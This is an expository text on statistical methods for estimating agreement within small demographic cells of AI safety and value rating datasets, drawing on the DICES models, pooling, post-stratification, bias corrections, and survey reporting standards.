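*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on how answers shift between people of different backgrounds, much as *ACE-Align* does. On five survey datasets, it reports estimates closer to the true distribution than the training data is, and needs up to 69% less real data. This is plausible because a small sample gives a noisy estimate of its population, which is also why pooling works.

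### Safety ratings from 252 people

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted multilevel models to ratings from three rounds of the DICES project. In each of the first two rounds, 96 raters from the United States and India judged the same 990 conversations, and some raters took part in both. The third round, DICES-350, had 104 raters. After removing 31 unreliable raters, Homan and colleagues had 101,286 judgments from 252 people, with each judgment coded as safe, unsure or unsafe.

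All of their models include a term for each rater and a term for each conversation, so hundreds of judgments from one harsh rater aren't treated as if they came from hundreds of independent people. Accounting for raters also matters for significance tests. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used the DICES-350 ratings to simulate a comparison of two models. The p-value was 0.045 when they kept track of which rater gave which rating, and 0.019 when they didn't.

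Homan and colleagues compared three levels of complexity:

- The *null* models contain only the rater and conversation terms.
- The *effects* models add race, gender, age, education and the round of rating.
- The *intersectional* models also let race interact with each of the other attributes and with the round.

They fitted these models to all the ratings. They then fitted them again to the conversations that experts had graded for severity of harm, using severity in place of the round, and tried letting the effect of severity vary from rater to rater. The paper refers to seven models in its text but lists eight in its results. The table shows each model's expected log predictive density, an estimate of how well it would predict new ratings. Higher (less negative) values are better.

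| Model | All ratings | Graded conversations | Graded, severity effect varies by rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | −56,412 | −35,303 | – |
| Effects | −47,374 | −26,554 | −26,514 |
| Intersectional | −47,349 | −26,548 | −26,510 |

The intersectional models scored best on both sets of ratings, but by small margins. Interactions improved the score by 25 points on all ratings and by 4 to 6 points on the graded conversations. Letting severity vary by rater improved the score on the graded conversations by about 40 points. The paper gives no standard errors for these differences. Homan and colleagues accept that the intersectional models predict about as well as the simpler ones, and value them for showing how attributes combine.

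The large gap in scores between the null models and the others is probably an artifact. Forty-four raters didn't report their race, and standard software drops such raters from any model that includes race. The score is a sum over ratings, so it improves when a model has fewer ratings to predict. Adding demographics and the round to the model for all ratings raised the share of variation explained only from 0.588 to 0.604, and adding interactions left it at 0.604.

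The next table gives the main interactions between race and other variables, on the model's underlying safety scale. Positive numbers mean more "unsafe" ratings than the separate effects of race and the other variable would predict.

| Interaction | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability that the direction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian × woman | −0.77 | −1.46 to −0.08 | 99% |
| South Asian × woman | 0.45 | −0.14 to 1.04 | 94% |
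| Indigenous × severity | 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.43 | 99% |
| Indigenous × high school or less | 1.14 | −0.23 to 2.75 | 94% |

The interaction for East Asian women is large. If a White man has a 10% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, the separate effects of being East Asian and being a woman would put an East Asian woman's chance at about 12%, but the interaction lowers it to about 3%. The evidence of an interaction for South Asian women is weaker because the interval includes zero.

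The results for Indigenous raters come from ten people. The model estimates that their chance of calling a conversation unsafe rises from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rises by 11 points. Homan and colleagues also describe less educated Indigenous raters as a "staggering" 3.12 times more likely than White raters to report content as unsafe. But their interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are also consistent with no difference. The model correctly reflects the uncertainty that comes with so few raters, but the description overstates the evidence.

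Age had a clearer effect, with older raters giving fewer "unsafe" ratings. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its coefficients and graph agree with each other.)

These models estimate the variance between raters and between conversations from the data, but they give the demographic terms a fixed, weak prior, which pools those terms only weakly. For South Asian raters in the second round, the estimate is 0.00 with an interval from −3.3 to 3.2, almost certainly because the data contain no such raters and the model returns its prior. Estimating a shared variance for the race-by-gender terms would pull the least certain ones towards zero. The models also include no three-way interactions, so their prediction for a young Black woman combines the estimates for young Black people and for Black women.

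The rater terms provide the best evidence about consensus. On the model's scale, the standard deviation between raters is 0.81 in the intersectional model for all ratings and 0.85 in the null model. The two models may not cover exactly the same raters, but the recorded attributes clearly explain little of the variation between raters, so people who share a profile disagree about safety nearly as much as people in general. For example, if an average rater with a given profile has a 10% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, a rater with the same profile who is one standard deviation harsher has a 32% chance, and one who is one standard deviation more lenient has a 2% chance.

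### Weighting cells to the population

A good estimate for every cell can still produce a misleading total if the sample doesn't match the population. *Post-stratification* corrects this by weighting each cell's estimate by the number of people it represents:

population share = Σ (people in the cell × estimated share in the cell) / total population.

Gelman and Hennig (2017) describe post-stratification as one of several procedures meant to align inferences with a common population of interest. Suppose 70% of a rating panel is young, and 80% of young raters support a rule, compared with 40% of older raters. Overall, 68% of the panel supports the rule. If 40% of the population is young, post-stratifying by age lowers the estimate to 56%.

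The WORLDVALUESBENCH probe set counts every group equally, so weighting its urban groups by population would bring the pooled answers closer to those of the world's city dwellers.

When data are sparse, post-stratification works best with a multilevel model. If one respondent represents 5% of the population, weighting the raw answers lets that person move the total by five points. A multilevel model first replaces the single answer with a more stable estimate, and also estimates answers for profiles that nobody in the sample has. The analyst still needs to know how many people in the population have each profile. A census may provide this for age by sex by education, but often not for religion or political views.

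To measure agreement in a larger group, such as all Buddhists in a country, the analyst should combine the weighted answers before calculating agreement. Suppose a group consists of two equally large profiles, with 90% support in one and 10% in the other. Two people drawn from the same profile agree 82% of the time, but two people drawn from the whole group agree only 50% of the time.

*Prompts to Proxies* (2025) applies a related method to language models. It creates a set of simulated respondents and weights them by regression on survey answers, instead of by population counts, so that their combined answers match the survey's. The method can recover a population's overall preferences, but many different patterns of agreement within profiles would produce the same totals, so a good match isn't evidence about any one profile.

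### What pooling can hide

Pooling reduces the average error across all cells, but it can increase the error for a group that really is unusual. Homan and colleagues open their paper with a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. If an analyst pulled each group's rate towards the overall 59%, giving the overall rate the weight of 20 raters, the estimates would be 64% for Black raters and 46% for White raters, and the gap would shrink from 34 percentage points to 18.

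Given the history of lynching in the United States, much of the original gap is probably real. The weight of 20 might suit a typical conversation but not this one. The models in the paper have a similar limitation because they contain no interaction between race and individual conversations. On the graded conversations, the modeled gap between Black and White raters can vary only with severity. Homan and colleagues mention that a multilevel model can include such terms, but none of their eight models does.

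An analyst can reduce this risk by adding terms for differences they have good reason to expect and checking the model's predictions on held-out respondents. Neither step helps much with a group of two or three people. If such a group has a distinctive view that no other attribute predicts, a pooled model will mostly treat that view as noise.

Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, identified a further problem that remains even when the model is correct. They studied maps that highlight the counties with the highest levels of something, such as cancer deaths or radon, a radioactive gas that collects in homes. In their radon data, the number of homes measured per county ranged from one to 261. Their formulas assume that radon levels vary randomly between counties, with no relation to the number of homes measured. The table shows a county's chance of being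 among the highlighted 10%, calculated from these formulas.

| Homes measured | Chance with raw averages | Chance with pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 7% | 13% |

Raw averages make counties with few measurements look extreme, while pooled estimates make them look average. In a simulation based on kidney cancer in US counties, the counties with the highest raw rates averaged 16,000 people and those with the highest pooled rates averaged 190,000, compared with 80,000 across all counties. A region with few measurements will look uniform on a pooled map even if its counties vary widely.

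The same thing happens with profiles. In raw data, people who share a rare profile look unanimous, while pooled estimates make rare profiles look like one another. A developer who concludes from the pooled estimates that minorities hold moderate, similar views has avoided a false consensus within groups but accepted one between them.

Gelman and Price suggest drawing several maps, each showing one set of true values that the model considers plausible, and trusting only the patterns that appear in most of them. If the model is correct, a county's chance of being highlighted on these maps doesn't depend on how many homes were measured there. They recommend three to seven maps for exploring data, but admit that most audiences would find them confusing and that they know of no satisfactory map for general use. For value data, a simple substitute is to publish each pooled estimate with its interval.

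### Overstated differences between small groups

Small cells make every group seem close to unanimous, so differences in agreement between groups look too small. Sampling error also pushes the groups' average answers apart, which makes differences in those averages look too large. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) also found overstated differences in tests of whether a model works equally well for different social groups. Six common measures of inequality between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group, all overstate the true differences on average.

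For one of these measures, the variance between groups, the excess has a simple formula:

expected variance of the sample shares = true variance between groups + average sampling variance.

The correction estimates each group's sampling variance and subtracts the average. Lum and colleagues estimate this variance as Y(1 − Y)/n for a group of n people with a sample share of Y. Bootstrapping the corrected figure gives badly wrong results, because resampling adds a second layer of sampling error. Their *double-corrected* estimate subtracts both layers.

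They tested this by simulating 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups either all had 50 people or ranged from 10 to 90. The table shows how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance.

| Simulation | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real differences, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| No real differences, unequal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
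| Real differences, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Real differences, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues then trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often it identified high earners in different racial and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear inequality by race and age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data were compatible with no differences between groups. This doesn't prove that the model was fair, and Lum and colleagues caution that small measured differences don't guarantee fairness.

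The simulated groups had at least ten people each, and the correction would not work as well in much smaller cells. The correction, Y(1 − Y)/n, is zero for any unanimous cell, which is also why the textbook interval has no width there. Suppose support is 60% in every profile and each cell has three people. The sample shares have a variance of 0.080, all of it sampling error, but the correction removes only 0.053 on average. The remainder implies a standard deviation of 16 points between profiles whose true support is identical. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the whole 0.080 on average, for the same reason that counting only pairs of different people removes the bias from measures of agreement.

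In a subgroup of one, dividing by n − 1 gives 0/0, and dividing by n gives zero, which leaves the variance between subgroups uncorrected. If support is 60% in every subgroup, the observed variance between subgroups of one is 0.24, although the true variance is zero.

### Why one respondent can't show agreement

A multilevel model can represent a person's answer with a profile term for what people with the same profile have in common and a rater term for what is particular to that person. When a profile has only one respondent, the two terms always occur together, so the data determine their sum but not the size of each.

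A model can still estimate agreement for a profile with only one respondent. It uses profiles with several respondents to estimate how much answers usually vary between profiles and among people with the same profile, then assumes that this profile is similar. The result might be a useful prediction, such as that two people with this profile would agree 54% of the time, but the single respondent's answers contribute almost nothing to it. The assumption is also hard to check, because profiles with only one respondent tend to be rarer than the profiles the model learned from.

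If every profile in a dataset has only one respondent, there are no profiles with more respondents to learn from. Software will usually still estimate how much the profiles differ, but the estimate will come from the prior and the model's other assumptions.

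## How many people each cell needs and what to report

No statistical model can measure agreement within a profile that has only one respondent, so developers who want to measure it have to recruit more people. How many they need depends on what they want to claim. Simulations give some guidance on how many it takes to recover a minority group's answers and to tell a better model from a worse one.

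### Recovering a minority's answers

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG, their model for estimating each group's answer to each item, by simulating 150 annotators who labelled 500 items with one of two labels. Each annotator belonged to a majority or a minority group, and the two groups' true answers differed on 20% of the items. On average, annotators labelled at random 10% of the time instead of giving their group's answer. Ivey and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of items on which NUTMEG correctly estimated the minority's answer.

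Five annotations per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority of 30%, but even 15 didn't match this for a minority of 10%. Both combinations average 1.5 minority annotations per item and would leave between 16% and 19% of items with none. The number of annotations from the group therefore seems to matter much more than the total. Ivey and colleagues accordingly advise dataset builders to make sure they cover each group rather than just collect more annotations.

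NUTMEG's 92% accuracy should also be compared with a baseline of 80%, which a method would score by always finding the majority's answer, because the groups agree on 80% of items. If all of NUTMEG's errors were on the items where the groups disagree, it recovered the minority's answer on only 60% of those items.

These are minimum requirements for an easy case, because the simulation guarantees a consensus within each group and NUTMEG only has to find it. Testing whether a consensus exists requires at least two group members per item, and usually many more.

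### Telling two models apart

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied how many ratings developers need to compare two AI models against human judgments. They fitted statistical distributions to existing datasets and used them to simulate human ratings and two models. One model matched the human distribution exactly and the other differed from it slightly, so a good test should favour the first.

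They found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics. With a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could be worthwhile, even though this meant fewer items. The best balance depended on the metric. Extra ratings per item helped most with mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's responses and the human ones. Extra items helped more when the metric counted the items on which each model came closer, because a small change in an item's score rarely changes which model is closer.

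Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a different person, although most raters judge many items. In May 2026, Pandita and colleagues dropped this assumption. They repeatedly resampled real ratings from DICES-350 and from a large dataset of toxic comments, either drawing new raters for each item or keeping the same raters across items. The table shows their results for mean absolute error with 20% or 30% of the worse model's responses altered at random. The best number of ratings per item is the one with the lowest p-value at the smallest total that gave a significant result.

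| Dataset | Responses altered | Best ratings per item, raters not tracked | Best ratings per item, raters tracked | Total ratings, not tracked | Total ratings, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 30% | 40 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DICES-350 | 20% | 80 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments | 30% | 9 | 20 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxic comments | 20% | 8 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Pandita and colleagues emphasise the increases from 40 to 100 and from 9 to 20, but both are much smaller when the worse model is closer to the better one. They also depend on the metric. When 30% of responses were altered, tracking raters did not change the best number of raters for accuracy, which stayed at 40 for DICES-350 and at one for toxic comments. The simulations went no higher than 100 raters, so the best number for DICES-350 could be higher. Only about five people rated each toxic comment, so a simulated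 panel of 20 includes the same people several times.

The need for more data is better supported. Suppose raters differ in how often they call conversations unsafe, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and ten raters each judge 100 conversations. The panel's average will typically be off by about 3.2 points (10/√10) because of who happened to be on it. An analyst who treats the 1,000 ratings as coming from 1,000 people would put this error at 0.3 points. The developer needs more raters to reduce the 3.2-point error, because the same ten people would judge any added conversations.

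Neither set of simulations measures agreement within demographic groups. Pandita and colleagues leave that to future work. Even 100 raters per item would mean only about three people in each of DIVE's 30 groups.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more groups, more people per group and more items. Suppose the budget covers 30,000 yes-or-no ratings from 30 groups, or 1,000 ratings per group. Suppose also that every rating comes from a different person and that opinion varies between items according to a Beta(2,2) distribution, as in the earlier filtering example. The table shows, in percentage points, what the developer could learn about one group.

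| Group members per item | Items | Standard error of the group's average pairwise agreement | Standard error of the group's share on one evenly split item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | no estimate possible | 50 |
| 2 | 500 | 2.2 | 35 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.6 | 22 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 30 | 33 | 2.2 | 9 |

Five to ten members per item work best for measuring how much a group agrees on average. A claim about a particular item needs 30 or more. If the developer only wants to know whether one group gives harsher ratings than another, one member per item, as in most of DIVE, is most efficient because it covers the most items.

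In practice each person rates many items. If everyone rates 50, each group's 1,000 ratings come from only 20 people, and the true errors are larger than those in the table. Recruiting 100 people to rate ten items each would give more information from the same number of ratings, though recruitment and training would cost more.

Doubling the number of groups to 60 would leave 500 ratings for each, which would increase the standard error of each group's average agreement by about 40%. It would also double the number of tests. Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing coarse and fine groups on the same questions to see whether the extra detail is justified. A developer can do this in a pilot study before paying for the full set of groups.

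### Quotas and population weights

Random recruitment is an expensive way to reach small groups. To get 30 people from a group that makes up 1% of the population, a developer would have to recruit 3,000 people on average. With a quota for that group, the developer would need to recruit only 30, but would also have to pay to find them.

The quotas must apply to combinations of attributes. A panel of 100 could meet separate quotas of 50 women and 50 people under 35 with 50 young women and 50 older men, and contain no young men or older women. Rastogi and colleagues avoided this in DIVE by recruiting for each combination of gender, age and ethnicity.

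Equal-sized samples are good for comparing groups but don't represent the population. Suppose a panel has 100 people from a group that makes up 90% of the population and 100 from a group that makes up the other 10%. If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second call a response unsafe, that is 45% of the panel but only 33% of the population. Wu and Bodhwani add that the result of equal weighting depends on how an analyst draws the groups, since splitting one group in two can increase its influence without changing anyone's opinion.

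Weighting corrects the average but makes it less precise. In this example, the weighted average from 200 people is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 122. A developer who only wants the population figure should therefore recruit in proportion to the population. One who also wants figures for small groups can compromise by oversampling those groups moderately.

### When statistical agencies withhold an estimate

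Statistical agencies have long had to decide which small groups to report on. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the rules that this US agency applies to percentages in its publications:

1. Withhold the estimate if the actual or effective sample size is below 30.
2. Calculate an exact 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the survey's design, and withhold the estimate if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide.
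3. If the interval is between 5 and 30 points wide, withhold the estimate if that width is more than 130% of the estimate itself.
4. Send any remaining estimate of 0% or 100% to an official for review, along with any that has fewer than eight degrees of freedom.

The *effective sample size* is the size of a simple random sample that would give the same precision. It is usually smaller than the actual sample because researchers interview people in clusters and weight their answers. Pew Research Center's *Sample sizes and margins of error, 2025 National Public Opinion Reference Survey* (2025) gives a margin of error of 8.9 points for 211 Asian adults, the same as for a simple random sample of about 121. In a survey with a similar loss of precision, a cell would need about 52 people to reach an effective sample size of 30.

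The survey groups locations into strata and samples some from each. The degrees of freedom are roughly the number of sampled locations minus the number of strata. With fewer than eight degrees of freedom, the variance estimate has a relative standard error of 50% or more, which makes it too uncertain to rely on.

Parker and colleagues explain that many of the agency's reports have no room for confidence intervals, so it needs a rule it can apply automatically. The minimum is 30 because estimates become more precise as samples grow, but precision doesn't improve sharply at 30. On an evenly split question, the standard error is 9.3 percentage points with 29 people and 9.1 with 30.

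The review of unanimous results is especially relevant to value datasets. The usual variance estimate for a unanimous cell is zero, which leaves the effective sample size undefined, so the agency uses the actual sample size instead. Parker and colleagues accept that a unanimous result can be important, for example when nobody in a group has a rare disease, but they want someone to check it.

If the limit on interval width were applied to opinions, it would favour cells whose members agree. In a simple random sample, a cell of exactly 30 people passes on a yes-or-no question only if at least 25 give the same answer. An evenly split cell needs nearly 50 people to pass. A reader who saw only the published cells would therefore overestimate agreement within the smaller ones, as with any filter based on agreement. Developers who want to compare agreement across cells should choose the cells by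 size alone and report how many they left out.

A fixed minimum number of respondents per cell is crude because different claims need different numbers of people. Value datasets have used minimums of 10, 30 or 100. Ruling out true support below 90% takes 36 unanimous respondents, so a minimum of 30 is too low for that claim. But the same minimum would discard every two-person cell, and thousands of those together can give a precise estimate of average agreement.

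The agency's rules let analysts publish an estimate that fails the standard if they justify it and add a footnote. *Reliability of Estimates*, the National Center for Health Statistics' guidance for users of its nutrition survey, also suggests merging groups, such as neighbouring age bands, or combining several rounds of the survey. These rules concern only statistical reliability. Confidentiality is a separate requirement, and it matters for value datasets because 11 attributes may be enough to identify a respondent.

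Survey organisations also don't report separate results for groups that are too small. Pew Research Center typically doesn't report the views of smaller US religious groups because the samples are small and the margins of error large. In *Appendix B*, which breaks down the answers of experts and the public, Pew explains that too few Hispanic or Black experts responded to report experts' views by race and ethnicity. Pew still includes their answers in the overall figures. Value datasets can do the same, because a respondent whose profile is too rare for a separate estimate still contributes to estimates for larger groups.

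### Reporting results for subgroups

Kraus and Kroll cite reviews showing that papers on language technology rarely report sample sizes, and that most of the studies that do are too small. Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for research on representing diverse preferences. Every result should state:

- what the model is supposed to do, such as match a group's distribution of answers
- whose judgments define success, and how the researchers sampled those people
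- how they collected the judgments and the model's responses
- which metric tests the claim

Any conclusion about a subgroup should also come with cell sizes and a measure of uncertainty, next to the overall result.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on data from 74 people in a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation and simulated the answers of the other 1,392. They then compared how well 12 characteristics, such as age and scepticism, predicted people's ability to tell true claims from false ones in the simulated and real data. The match was 0.85 overall, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.40 among conservatives.

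Choi and colleagues report that there were 215 conservatives and that the 95% interval for this result runs from 0.00 to 0.65, and they call the differences between groups only suggestive. Without those details, the result would look like a serious failure for one political group. Smaller groups also tend to score lower because their correlations are noisier. Comparing the result with random sets of 215 respondents would show how much of the gap comes from group size.

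A dataset that claims to show agreement within profiles needs a few more figures. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question with three options, and 50%, 30% and 20% choose each one. They have 570 different profiles: 400 with one respondent, 100 with two, 50 with four and 20 with ten. The developer also shuffles the profiles among respondents thousands of times, as in a permutation test. The report could look like this:

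| | Real data | Shuffled profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Singletons, share of profiles | 70% | 70% |
| Singletons, share of respondents | 40% | 40% |
| Largest cell | 10 people | 10 people |
| Unanimous profiles, including singletons | 450 of 570 (79%) | 77% |
| Unanimous profiles with at least two respondents | 50 of 170 (29%) | 24% |
| Average pairwise agreement, profiles with at least two respondents | 44% (95% interval 40% to 48%) | 38% (95% of shuffles between 34% and 42%) |

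The average in the last row weights each profile by its number of respondents. The developer should say so, because other weights would give a different figure.

Although 79% of profiles were unanimous, shuffled profiles produce almost the same figure, so a developer who reported only the 79% would give a false impression of widespread consensus. Pairwise agreement shows a real but modest effect. People who share a profile agree about six percentage points more often than chance would predict, but they still disagree more often than they agree.

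The estimate covers only the 60% of respondents who share a profile with someone else, so it provides no information about agreement in the other 400 profiles. It also doesn't show which profiles have a consensus. Even if all ten people in one of the largest cells agreed, true support could be as low as 69%. To make a claim about one of those profiles, the developer would have to recruit more people who share it.
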